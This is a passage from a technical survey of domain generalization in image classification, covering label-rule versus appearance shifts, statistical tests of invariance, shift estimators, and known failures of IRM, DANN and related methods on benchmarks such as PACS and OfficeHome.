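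This would probably do little harm on PACS, because most of its seven classes are as different as guitar and giraffe. That difference also weakens Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's silhouette argument. For a silhouette to change its label within PACS, it would have to suggest one of the seven classes in a sketch and another in a photograph. A house that looks like a birdhouse doesn't qualify, because PACS has no birdhouses. A rough drawing of a horse might pass for a dog, but that would again be a case of lost information.

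### Sparse, exaggerated and mistaken drawings

In *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of detail in drawings directly. They showed more than 5,000 people photographs of objects with the objects' names, and randomly assigned each person 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to make each drawing. About 1,700 people then labelled 8,192 of the drawings, choosing from a menu of 1,854 words. The less time the artist had, the more varied the labels were. The random assignment makes differences in artists' skill an unlikely explanation. The labelling convention also stayed the same, since every viewer had the same instructions and menu.

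More varied labels are a sign of lost information. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the variety by Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits if everyone gives the same label and 1 bit if the answers split evenly between two. If a style changed the right label, the most common answer would change, but entropy might not rise. They also pooled the answers for 16 drawings of each object, so entropy can be high even when no single drawing is ambiguous. For example, eight drawings that everyone calls a lion and eight that everyone calls a dog would score 1 bit.

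The study also used CLIPasso, a program that generates sketches with more or fewer strokes. People labelled its most detailed sketches much as they labelled human ones, but they labelled its sparser sketches differently from human sketches of the same objects. The program and the human artists apparently simplify in different ways, like the two illustrators who give pointed ears to different animals. This is an appearance shift, because the relation between object and drawing changed while the labelling task stayed the same.

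Exaggeration in drawings is also an appearance shift. The paper on the *Sketchy Database* describes elephants with big ears, smiling spiders and stick-figure limbs, and notes that other people can usually understand such drawings. A network trained on photographs may well fail on them even though no label has changed.

Artists also make plain mistakes, but these seem rare. *Sketch-Specific Data Augmentation for Freehand Sketch Recognition* (2019) reports 918 drawings marked as erroneous in the same database and keeps the other 74,553, an error rate of 1.2%. With two labels, random errors at that rate would lower a label probability from 0.9 to 0.89.

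### Household objects and land use

Objects differ between places as well as between styles. Families might cook on gas hobs in one country and over open fires in another. If annotators in both countries call these "stove", only the appearance has changed, and a network trained on hobs lacks examples of fires. If annotators in only one of the countries call the fire a "fireplace", the rule has changed too. Either change can lower a model's accuracy, so comparing accuracy between countries doesn't separate them. Having annotators from several countries name the same photographs would help.

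Land-use classes in satellite images describe what people do in a place, and a picture from above shows only part of that. Suppose a certain kind of flat roof usually covers a school in one region and a warehouse in another. P(Y given X) then differs between the regions, even though everyone agrees on what a school is. This is a change in the abduction map due to missing information. The satellite comparison by Cai and colleagues doesn't settle whether the labelling rule also changed, because the size of the apparent change depended on the features.

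The evidence from human labels is strongest for lost information and appearance shifts. It also shows that changing the labelling procedure can change the labelling rule, but it includes no clear case where a change in style changed the rule.

### A kernel test of three invariances on PACS

Statistical tests compare whole distributions instead of individual pictures. Behnam and Wang tested three of the requirements that invariance methods impose on a representation. They checked whether the distributions of the label given the features, the features given the label, and the features alone each stay the same across training domains.

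Each requirement says that the domain is independent of something else. To measure dependence, Behnam and Wang use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares images in pairs. A function called a kernel gives each pair a similarity score. For two feature vectors z and z′, the score is

exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

which is close to 1 if the vectors are close together and close to 0 if they are far apart. The number σ sets what counts as close. For domains, the score is 1 if both images come from the same domain and 0 if they don't. With n images, this gives two n × n tables of scores, K for features and L for domains. Next, we shift the scores in each table so that every row and every column averages zero. Writing K̃ and L̃ for the shifted tables,

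HSIC = (1/n²) × Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ

The result is large if images with similar features tend to come from the same domain. With unlimited data and a suitable kernel, it is zero only if features and domain are independent.

For example, suppose there are four images, two from each of two domains, and the two images in each domain have identical features that are very different from those in the other domain. Every shifted score is then +½ or −½, the two tables match everywhere, and HSIC is 0.25. If each domain instead has one image of each kind, the products cancel and HSIC is 0.

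The first two requirements also hold either the features or the label fixed. For these, Behnam and Wang use regression to predict the two remaining quantities from the fixed one, then compute HSIC on the prediction errors. For example, if the domain adds no information about the label once the features are known, the errors in predicting the label should be unrelated to the errors in predicting the domain.

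The statistic is almost never exactly zero in a finite sample, so the paper uses a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to break any link with the domain and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the one from the unshuffled data. Each row of the table shows the PACS result for the three domains that remain after holding one out.

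| Held-out domain | Requirement closest to holding | p-value | Training runs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Label given features | 0.008 | 5 of 5 |
| Art painting | Features given label | 0.021 | 5 of 5 |
| Cartoon | Label given features | 0.037 | 4 of 5 |
| Sketch | Features given label | 0.014 | 5 of 5 |

All four p-values are below 0.05, so Behnam and Wang conclude that none of the three requirements holds exactly on any split. The p-values are only for the requirement with the smallest violation, but it is reasonable to infer that the other two also fail, since their violations are larger.

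Running four tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. All four results remain significant under Holm's correction, a standard remedy that compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next smallest with 0.05/3, and so on.

Behnam and Wang extracted the features with a frozen ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet, followed by small layers that they trained. Although the training penalized violations of the requirements, the test still found violations in the features.

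### What the rejections mean

All three requirements can fail without a label-rule shift. The two illustrators from the earlier example break them just by drawing ears differently. We assume the only feature is whether the ears are pointed.

- The features differ, because 50% of the first illustrator's animals have pointed ears and 45% of the second's.
- The features given the label differ, because 90% of cats have pointed ears in one domain and 30% in the other.
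- The label given the features differs, because pointed ears usually mean a cat in the first domain and a dog in the second.

People still agree on which animals are cats. The PACS results are therefore evidence against methods that require one of these invariances to hold exactly, but not evidence for or against a fixed deduction map.

The regression step can also make the test reject the requirement when it holds. The step assumes that prediction errors have the same distribution whatever the value of the variable held fixed. Class labels usually violate this assumption, because errors are small for an obvious horse and large for a vague outline. Errors in predicting the domain vary in the same way. If the same images make both the label and the domain hard to predict, the two errors tend to be large together, and HSIC can be positive even though the domain adds no information about the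 label.

The test can also miss violations. Behnam and Wang generated artificial data in which features and label influence each other, so that none of the three requirements holds. They tried five balances between the two directions of influence. The average p-value was between 0.011 and 0.033 for four of them, but 0.18 when the two directions were equally strong. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence for invariance. With enough images, the test can also give a low p-value when the violation is too small to affect accuracy.

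The small number of domains is a more serious limit. PACS has thousands of images but only four domains, and each test compares three of them. More images from those three would make the comparison more precise, but we would learn nothing from them about a fourth style. The table also shows that the requirement that comes closest to holding changes with the domain left out, so it is not a fixed property of PACS.

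Even on artificial data, the method needs several domains to identify the right requirement reliably. In one series of experiments, it chose correctly in 71.5% of runs with two domains, 89.0% with three and 97.0% with five. For PACS, Behnam and Wang measured the margin by which the best requirement beat the second best, then looked at runs on artificial data with similar margins. The method had chosen correctly in 86% of the runs with margins like those for photo and sketch, and in 65% of the runs with margins like those for art painting and cartoon.

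### Estimating covariate and concept shift

Chen and Xia estimate the size of a shift instead of testing whether one exists. Let γ be their matching of old inputs with nearby new ones, x an old input and x′ the new input matched with it. In symbols, the two parts of the shift are

input shift = average over γ of distance(x, x′), plus a small penalty

rule shift = average over γ of W(P_old(Y given x), P_new(Y given x′))

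Here W is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn the first label distribution into the second.

Both parts are hard to estimate. When inputs have many features, two random samples from the same distribution can look far apart, which inflates the estimate of the input shift. Chen and Xia therefore split each domain's sample in half, then measure the distance between halves from different domains and between halves from the same domain. They square both distances, subtract the second square from the first, and take the square root. If the distances are 5 and 4, for example, the estimate is √(25 − 16) = 3.

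The difficulty with the rule shift is that each image normally has a single label, so its label distribution is unknown. The estimator compares the single labels of matched images:

estimated rule shift = Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ × distance(yᵢ, y′ⱼ)

This formula needs labels from both domains, and it gives too high a value if labels are noisy. In Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels are flipped. If a network's features contain only the shape of the digit, the true rule shift is zero, but two matched images of the same kind of digit still have different labels with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. Chen and Xia prove an upper limit on this overestimate, which depends on how unpredictable the labels are. In their simulations with a true shift of 1.0, the estimate was too high by 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 1.45 when the standard deviation was 2.

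On Colored MNIST, they trained a network by ERM on the two domains in which colour usually agrees with the label, then compared those domains with the one in which it usually disagrees. The estimated rule shift was between 1.45 and 1.49, depending on the strength of the penalty. If labels are written as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the distance between them is the sum of the absolute differences, two different labels are 2 apart, so about 72% to 74% of the matched images had different labels.

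As a check, suppose the features contained only colour, which agrees with the label in 85% of the training images on average and in 10% of the test images. Matched images would then have different labels with probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. The actual figure is slightly lower, as we would expect if the network relied mostly on colour and a little on shape.

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST so that the link between shape and label is the same in every domain. The estimate is still high because the network's features contain colour, and the link between colour and label reverses. The high estimate is a good warning that this network will fail in the test domain, but it does not show that annotators changed how they label digits.

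Chen and Xia also use the two shifts to limit the error in the new domain:

new error ≤ old error + a × input shift + b × rule shift

The factor a depends on how quickly the prediction and the loss can change when the features change, and b depends on how quickly the loss can change when the label changes. They computed this limit repeatedly during training for ERM and two methods that align features across domains, CORAL and MMD. On Colored MNIST, the limit followed the test error closely, and the alignment methods had lower limits and lower errors than ERM. On PACS, where they used the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the limit was much looser but still followed the trend of the test error within each run.

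The PACS result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The limit includes the old error, and both the old error and the test error normally fall during training. The limit and the test error could therefore move together even if the estimated shifts were uninformative. The trend also concerns the sum of all three terms, so it doesn't show how much of the loss on PACS comes from a change in the rule.

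The matching causes a further problem on PACS. If the network's features place a sketched dog closest to a photographed horse, the estimator compares the labels "dog" and "horse" and counts the difference as rule shift. If 20% of the sketches had such partners, the estimate would be 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 2, even if every picture had the correct label. A high estimate may therefore mean that the network recognises sketches badly rather than that people label them differently.

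### How the features affect the answer

Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *What's in a Latent?*, show that some networks' features separate domains much better than others. They grouped images by their features, without using the domain labels, and measured how well the groups matched the true domains. Their score, normalized mutual information, is 0 if the groups are unrelated to the domains and 1 if they coincide. On PACS, the score ranged from 0.54 with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, to 0.85 with DiT, which generates images. On OfficeHome, it ranged from 0.08 with ResNet-50 to 0.38 with DINOv2, which learns from images without labels.

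A researcher could find a large or a small difference between the OfficeHome domains by choosing a different network, even though the images were the same each time. Estimates of how much the labelling rule shifts have the same problem because they also depend on the features.

One response is to measure the shift in the features that the final predictor will use, as Chen and Xia do. This makes sense for estimating that predictor's error, but it doesn't answer the question about people and their labels, which doesn't depend on any network.

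### Changes that leave no trace in the training data

Behnam and Wang's test compares training domains with each other. If annotators apply a different rule only in the held-out domain, no test on the training data can detect the change, because those data are the same as they would be under a single rule.

Chen and Xia's estimator avoids this problem by using labels from the new domain. Benchmark researchers have these labels, but someone who wants to use a model in a new setting often doesn't. Even with labels, data on X and Y alone would not show which of the two maps had changed.

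Jalaldoust and Bareinboim point to an indirect sign of a label-rule shift on PACS. During training, their model's risk stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 on the training domains but ranged from about 0.02 to 0.34 on the held-out domain. Versions of the model with the same training risk could differ by about 0.2 in risk on the held-out domain. They regard this as consistent with a change in the deduction map. But they found a similarly loose relation between the two risks on the Colored MNIST domain with reversed colours, where the link between shape and label is fixed by construction. An ordinary appearance shift can therefore produce the same pattern.

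The deduction map can be measured directly only if the latent cause is known. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim met this condition with artificial data based on their moral panels. They had a language model answer 680 moral dilemmas, each time with one of 27 moral profiles in its instructions. The three panels had different mixes of profiles and 14,000 answers each. Because the researchers knew the profile behind every answer, they could estimate the deduction map separately for each panel.

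For profiles with enough data, the estimates matched the map for all panels combined almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 1.000, where 1 means that two sets of numbers are proportional. The median over all profiles was only about 0.7, which Jalaldoust and Bareinboim attribute to rare profiles with too few answers. The same model answered for every panel, so the true map could not differ between panels. If that explanation is right, even a stable rule can look unstable when some causes are rare. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call this a check that their method is consistent and say it is not evidence that the map is stable on PACS or OfficeHome.

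A comparable experiment with pictures seems feasible, because Mukherjee and colleagues' collection already links each drawing to a photograph of a known object. With labels for both, researchers could see whether the most common name for an object differs between drawing and photograph, or whether the answers only become more varied. They could then apply the same procedure to the domains of a benchmark.

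### OfficeHome as a counter-case

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim expect the labelling rule to be more stable in OfficeHome, even though it also mixes art, clipart and photographs, because its domains differ mainly in style. If they are right, label-rule shifts may not be common in image benchmarks. Thomas and Ghadiyaram's work supports their reasoning. They describe clipart as having bold edges and real-world photographs as having softer ones, while the structure of the objects partly overlaps across domains. They also found that many real-world photographs resemble product pictures and art in the features of the image generators they studied.

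Their scores fit this description only loosely. The number of groups depends on the number of classes, which is 65 in OfficeHome and seven in PACS, and having more groups can automatically lower the score. For example, with four equally common domains and 64 equally large groups, the score would be only 0.5 even if every group contained pictures from a single domain. The low scores for OfficeHome are therefore partly a result of the method.

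Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's own method had the best average accuracy on OfficeHome but not on PACS, which suggests the same conclusion. However, they offer a second explanation, that OfficeHome's 65 classes give their method more information about the hidden causes. The result can't show which explanation is right.

In the sketch studies, people disagreed with the recorded label mostly when categories were similar, like monitor and TV. OfficeHome's 65 categories of everyday objects leave more room for such pairs than the seven classes of PACS. If the people who labelled the clipart separated similar objects differently from those who labelled the photographs, OfficeHome could have the larger label-rule shift, even though its styles differ less.

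## What does insisting on invariance cost when it holds only roughly?

Suppose again that annotators label a certain shape A with probability 0.9 in photographs and 0.4 in sketches. In an equal mix of the two styles, a classifier that uses only the shape does best by always answering A, which is right for 65% of the pictures with this shape. A classifier that also uses the style can answer A for photographs and "not A" for sketches. It is right for 90% of these photographs and 60% of these sketches, or 75% overall.

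The gap is similar in the worst domain. Always answering A gives 40% accuracy on sketches. A classifier that ignores style can guarantee at most 50% in both domains, by answering A at random half the time. The classifier that uses style gets at least 60% in each.

A method that requires exactly the same labelling rule everywhere can lose much more accuracy. If there is a second, equally common shape that annotators label A with probability 0.1 in photographs and 0.6 in sketches, accuracy is still 65% from shape alone and 75% from shape and style. But the rule from shape to label differs between the styles, so a method that ignores style and requires a stable rule has to discard shape too, which leaves it with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

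Suppose the rule is almost stable, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 in sketches instead of 0.4 and 0.6. Shape alone then gives 87.5% accuracy, but it still fails an exact test of invariance, and a method that discards shape still gets 50%. Real methods are less brittle, since they mostly use penalties and finite samples, which allow small violations.

Ignoring style adds much less squared error here than discarding the shape as well. If the label probability differs by δ between two equally common styles, the best single prediction is the midpoint, which is off by δ/2 in each style, so ignoring style adds δ²/4 to the expected squared error. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, that is about 0.0006. Discarding the shape as well would add another 0.14.

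All of this assumes labelled examples of both styles. A model cannot gain the extra ten points on a style that is missing from its training data.

### When adding style to the model is not enough

Even with labelled examples of every style, the form of the model can limit its accuracy. Suppose a classifier adds one number for the shape and one for the style, and answers A if the total is positive. In the two-shape example, the better answers for sketches are the reverse of those for photographs, and no such sum can produce that pattern. The classifier can give the better answer for at most three of the four combinations of shape and style, so its accuracy is at most 70%.

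Jiang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. In their model, each domain has a position c on a scale, and the weights that link content to label are β_base + c × β_shift. They compare a single predictor, trained on all domains together, with one that knows each domain's rule. The average extra risk of the single predictor is at least

constant × Var(c) × (size of β_shift)²

where the size also takes into account how much the content varies. The extra risk is zero only if the domains share a position or the rule doesn't depend on it. As with δ²/4, a rule that changes half as much costs a quarter as much.

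The result covers only predictors that add a linear function of content to a linear function of style. It also assumes that content is independent of both style and the domain's position. In a deep network, the weight on content can depend on style, so the bound doesn't show that ordinary training of such a network must fail.

### Aligned features and unequal label frequencies

Feature alignment has a different problem, which arises even when the labelling rule stays the same. Suppose dogs make up half the pictures in the old domain and 90% in the new one. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them answers "dog" equally often in both, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. For example, if it answers "dog" half the time, it must be wrong on at least 40% of the new pictures.

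Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that also covers partly aligned features. It applies to two classes when the input fully determines the label:

old error + new error ≥ ½ × (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the label frequencies of the two domains, and d_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound requires d_Y to be at least as large as d_Z.

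In the dog example with perfect alignment, the lower bound on total error is only about 0.07, compared with 0.4 from direct counting, but it rises as alignment improves. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which align features and minimize training error are fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ. That seems too strong for small differences. If dogs made up 50% of one domain and 55% of the other, direct counting would give a minimum total error of only 0.05.

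Zhao and colleagues show that alignment can also fail when the label frequencies match, using an example in which each input is a single number. The old inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. The new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A single rule that assigns 1 to inputs between −½ and 1½, and 0 to the rest, labels both sets correctly.

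Adding 1 to every old input and subtracting 1 from every new one aligns the two domains perfectly, because both sets then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the interval in the old domain and to the lower half in the new one. At every point, a classifier's answer is wrong in exactly one domain, so the two error rates add up to 100%. One rule fitted both domains before the alignment, which created the label-rule shift. The unstable rule that Cai and colleagues found in DANN's features for satellite images may be a milder case of this.

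Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four pairs of digit datasets with different class frequencies. Accuracy on the new dataset peaked within about ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the old dataset kept rising. The decline is consistent with their bound, although ordinary overfitting to the old dataset could produce a similar curve.

### Known failures of invariant risk minimization

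Invariant risk minimization (IRM) allows the feature distributions to differ, so the argument about label frequencies doesn't apply to it. But researchers found several other problems with IRM within two years of its publication.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with stable features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies by domain. If the input is a linear function of these features and data are unlimited, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training domains than dimensions of environmental features. When there are not, it relies on environmental features. PACS has three training domains, so this guarantee would cover at most two dimensions of style, which is too few even for colour, texture and line width.

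Their nonlinear result is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that nearly minimizes IRM's penalized objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal invariant predictor on the training domains. Far from those domains, it behaves like an ERM predictor, and its accuracy is close to zero where the environmental correlations reverse. Training may never find this predictor, but a low penalty on the training domains can't rule it out.

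The practical version of IRM has its own flaw, which Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) demonstrate in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* with two binary clues modelled on Colored MNIST. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% in the test domain. The table gives each predictor's loss, defined as half the squared error.

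| Predictor | Loss in training domains | Loss in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM (shape only) | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

These losses are calculated for unlimited data, so a larger sample wouldn't reduce them. But all three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so they are equally accurate and the losses come only from their confidence.

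The practical version fails because its condition is too weak. It checks only whether multiplying all predictions by some constant would lower the loss in a training domain. With labels of +1 and −1, the predictor it selects gives ±0.956 when shape and colour agree and ±0.294 when they don't. No rescaling lowers its loss in either domain. But among pictures with a prediction of 0.956, the average label is 0.946 in one domain and 0.929 in the other. Exact IRM would reject this predictor because the two averages differ.

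Other methods, such as risk extrapolation (REx), penalize differences in risk between domains. In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) show that this penalty can fail when the stable features change in frequency between domains and some cases are harder than others. Suppose the ideal predictor errs on 5% of clear pictures and 30% of vague ones, whether they are photographs or sketches. If 20% of photographs and 60% of sketches are vague, its error is 10% on photographs and 20% on sketches. REx penalizes that gap even though the labelling rule is the same in both domains. Wong and colleagues propose weighting the examples so that both domains have the same mix of stable features before comparing their risks. They also find that IRM needs more data to work well under this kind of shift.

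Even a correctly identified invariance may not be worth using in full. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error among those that are stable across domains. In one example, the label affects two variables, one whose mechanism can change and one whose mechanism is stable, and the changeable variable also affects the stable one. A predictor that uses the stable variable can then have a larger worst-case error than one that ignores it. They also give a condition, testable from data, under which using all the stable information is optimal.

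### Fewer shared features as domains are added

More training domains should make it easier to tell stable features from unstable ones, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result depends on having enough domains. But a useful feature may fail in any domain that is added. For example, texture may help identify animals in photographs and paintings but hardly at all in line drawings. A method that requires every feature to behave alike in all three styles has to give up texture even for photographs.

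Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, turn this into a formal argument. They score a representation Z by

I(Z; Y) − λ × Σ I(Z; D given Y)

The first term measures how much the features reveal about the label. The sum, taken over all pairs of domains, measures how much the features reveal about the domain once the label is known. These penalties are never negative, so adding a domain can't raise the score. If the best representation is also exactly invariant for every set of domains, its information about the label can't increase as domains are added.

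That last condition is strong. The proof also assumes that I(Z; Y) stays the same when a domain is added to the data, but new pictures would normally change it. Losing information about the training labels is not necessarily harmful, because the discarded part may be a shortcut that would have failed in the next domain.

Their experiment suggests that enforcing invariance lowers accuracy when the penalty is heavy. They trained CORAL on a version of MNIST with rotated and coloured digits, adding domains while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. With the lightest penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% and ended at 69.4%. With the heaviest, it peaked at 67.7% and ended at 59.8%. Adding domains left fewer images in each, which may explain part of the decline, but not why heavier penalties led to larger drops.

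A test on PACS isolates the effect of alignment more cleanly. Nguyen and colleagues used a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sets how much each sub-network contributes to a prediction. It reached 89.1% accuracy without alignment, 87.1% when each class was aligned across all domains, and 87.0% when randomly chosen combinations were aligned. Their own method, in which the router selects what to align, reached 90.9%, but only 89.0% without two extra terms that regulate the router. The evidence that global alignment hurts is therefore clearer than the evidence that selective alignment helps.

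### How invariance methods compare with ERM

The best-known comparison is DomainBed, in which every method used the same network and tuning budget. The table shows its 2021 results, as Jalaldoust and Bareinboim reproduce them. CDANN is a variant of DANN that matches features class by class.

| Method | PACS average (%) | PACS sketches (%) | OfficeHome average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.3 | 66.5 |
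| IRM | 83.5 | 76.1 | 64.3 |
| DANN | 83.6 | 73.5 | 65.9 |
| CDANN | 82.6 | 73.5 | 65.8 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 |

IRM, DANN and CDANN all did worse than ERM on both data sets. CORAL did better, so requiring similar features is not always harmful. CORAL matches only means and covariances, which constrains the features less than matching whole distributions does.

On PACS, most of DANN's shortfall against ERM came from two styles. It was 5.8 points behind on sketches and 3.4 behind on cartoons, but 1.7 ahead on paintings. We would expect this if the label rule changed most in drawings, but also if drawings contain less detail, so that a network needs all of it. OfficeHome doesn't show this pattern, since DANN was slightly ahead of ERM on clipart.

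CORAL no longer leads ERM in a newer comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. With a ResNet-50 network, ERM scored 83.8% on PACS and CORAL 83.5%. On OfficeHome, ERM scored 66.6% and CORAL 66.0%. CORAL was also behind on two harder collections, by 3.4 points on TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from different camera sites) and 2.4 points on DomainNet (a large collection of photographs and drawings). Changing the network mattered more than changing the method. ERM with DeiT-S, a small transformer, reached 86.2% on PACS and 72.2% on OfficeHome.

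The gap is wider on tabular data. Reddy and colleagues compared methods on benchmarks for tasks such as predicting income or hospital readmission.

| Method | Accuracy in familiar domains (%) | Accuracy in new domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (ERM with decision trees) | 85.2 | 77.0 |
| Neural network with ERM | 83.6 | 73.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 64.9 |
| VREx (a form of REx) | 59.7 | 63.1 |

These figures are averages over five random choices of settings, which puts methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage. IRM and VREx also did badly in familiar domains, so their results don't show a trade-off between accuracy there and robustness in other domains. Poor tuning probably explains much of the gap.

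When Reddy and colleagues restricted XGBoost to variables that are conservatively classed as causes of the label, its accuracy in new domains fell from 77.0% to 69.9%. Accuracy also dropped more between familiar and new domains with causes alone (11.3 points) than with all variables (8.2 points). The restriction should have helped in new domains if the direct causes had a stable relation to the label and the other variables were mostly unstable. Reddy and colleagues attribute such results to hidden causes whose frequencies differ between domains, and for which the extra variables are partial proxies.

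### When invariance pays

The case for invariance is strongest when a shortcut reverses. Kamath and colleagues also analyse clues with the same strengths as in the original Colored MNIST, where colour is a stronger clue than shape in training but its link to the label reverses in the test domain. ERM follows colour, so it is wrong on 90% of the test cases and has a loss of 0.985. Exact IRM uses only shape and has a loss of 0.375, the same as in training. Always predicting 0, halfway between the labels, gives a loss of 0.5, which is also better than ERM.

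Getting this benefit in practice is harder. In the DomainBed results for Colored MNIST, IRM was 10.2% accurate on the domain with reversed colours, and ERM was 10.0% accurate. Each method's settings were chosen by accuracy on the training domains, where following colour gives the best score. A method that can ignore colour may therefore still end up with settings that make it use colour.

Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that ERM by itself approaches an invariant predictor as the training domains differ more. They changed the second training domain of Colored MNIST so that colour agreed with the label in 50% of cases instead of 80%, and tested on the domain with reversed colours.

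| Method | Colour agrees in 90% and 80% | Colour agrees in 90% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Network trained on grey images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

ERM improved by 21 points, but only to about the level of guessing. IRM improved twice as much and overtook ERM. More varied domains therefore made IRM more useful, which only partly agrees with Zheng and Teng's argument.

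Their change made the domains differ, but it also lowered the average agreement between colour and label from 85% to 70%, below the 75% for shape. With unlimited data, ERM should then follow shape when the two clues conflict, because shape is more reliable.

The same confusion affects their regression example, which resembles the linear one from *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label is a cause plus noise of variance 1, and a second input is the label plus noise of variance c. ERM gives the cause a relative weight of c/(1 + c), so it relies on the cause more when the second input is noisier. This weight averages 0.64 over domains with c = 1, 2 and 3, and 0.90 over thirty domains with c from 1 to 30. But a single domain with c = 15.5, the average of those thirty, would give 0.94. ERM does better here because the second input is unreliable, whether or not the domains differ.

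Zheng and Teng tested only synthetic data. Their proof that ERM finds an invariant predictor also assumes that no hidden variable affects the relation between input and label, so it doesn't cover the confounded settings that Reddy and colleagues, and Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, study.

### Changes that people notice and a robust classifier ignores

Invariance can also be excessive within a single domain. Many defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, require the same answer for every image within some distance ε of a given image. This is sensible if no change of that size alters the right label, but a few faint strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. If those strokes fit within ε, a classifier that labels the 3 correctly and meets the requirement must also label the 8 as a 3.

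Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits in 2020. They made small changes that led people to give a digit a different label, while classifiers trained or even proved to be robust to changes of that size still gave the original label. Standard robustness tests treat the original label as correct, so they count these errors as successes.

A smaller ε reduces the problem but makes the model more vulnerable to ordinary attacks. A single value may not suit every image, because some digits are much closer to another class than others are. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to whether the label changes, since a change in lighting can alter every pixel without changing the label, while a short stroke in the right place changes it.

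### Augmentation that changes the label

Data augmentation builds invariance into the training data by adding altered copies of each image, such as crops, rotations or versions in another style, with the original label. The network then learns to give the same answer to all of them. If an alteration changes the right label, the copy is mislabelled. For instance, turning a 6 upside down produces a 9 labelled as a 6.

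Such errors differ from random label noise because they are all in the same direction. Suppose a program turns photographs of the shape at the start of this section into sketches and keeps their labels. The copies then have label A with probability 0.9, while annotators would choose A for real sketches with probability 0.4. A network trained on the copies learns to answer A for sketches, and adding more copies only makes it more confident in that answer. It is right about real sketches 40% of the time, while "not A" would be right 60% of the time.

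If style itself changes the right label, photographs redrawn as sketches need new labels. If only the annotators' convention differs, the original labels are still correct under the convention for photographs. If everyone labels sketches and photographs alike, the original labels are correct and the redrawn copies are probably useful.

Cropping can cause a milder version of the problem in ordinary photographs. A crop from a picture of a desk may show only the keyboard but keep the label "desk". Polina Kirichenko and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 on ImageNet, where augmentation raises average accuracy but can lower accuracy on individual classes by as much as 20%. Most of the affected classes were ambiguous, often appeared together in one picture, or differed only in fine details. Some of the apparent losses disappeared when the researchers used annotations that allow several correct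 labels per image, because the network had predicted the label of another object in the picture. Where losses remained, adjusting the augmentation for each class improved accuracy.

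## How is a worst-case predictor computed when some causes are unobserved?

When a hidden cause affects both the input and the label, there may be no features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Instead of such features, a worst-case predictor needs a plausible target set, which here contains all the target distributions that fit the training data and the stated assumptions.

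For a single input we can do this by hand. In the earlier example with two hidden causes, the label has probability 0.9 under one and 0.2 under the other, and the training data give 0.76 overall. If only the abduction map can change, the label probability q in the target lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9. Let p be the predicted probability, and let the loss be cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the label that occurred. The expected loss is

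−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

For a fixed p, the loss is a straight line in q, so it is always highest at one end of the range. Predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 for every q, and any other prediction does worse at one of the ends. If the range ran from 0.6 to 0.9, the best prediction would be 0.6, the end nearer to 0.5.

With images, nobody knows the hidden causes, the two maps or the resulting ranges. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), which searches over possible maps and trains a predictor against the worst ones it finds.

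### Partial transportability

Transportability is the study of what one can work out about a new domain from old data and causal assumptions. Sometimes the answer is exact, as in a case from *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) where no unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the label. If the label's mechanism is also the same in both domains and its direct causes are known, a predictor learned from enough old data needs no labels from the new domain.

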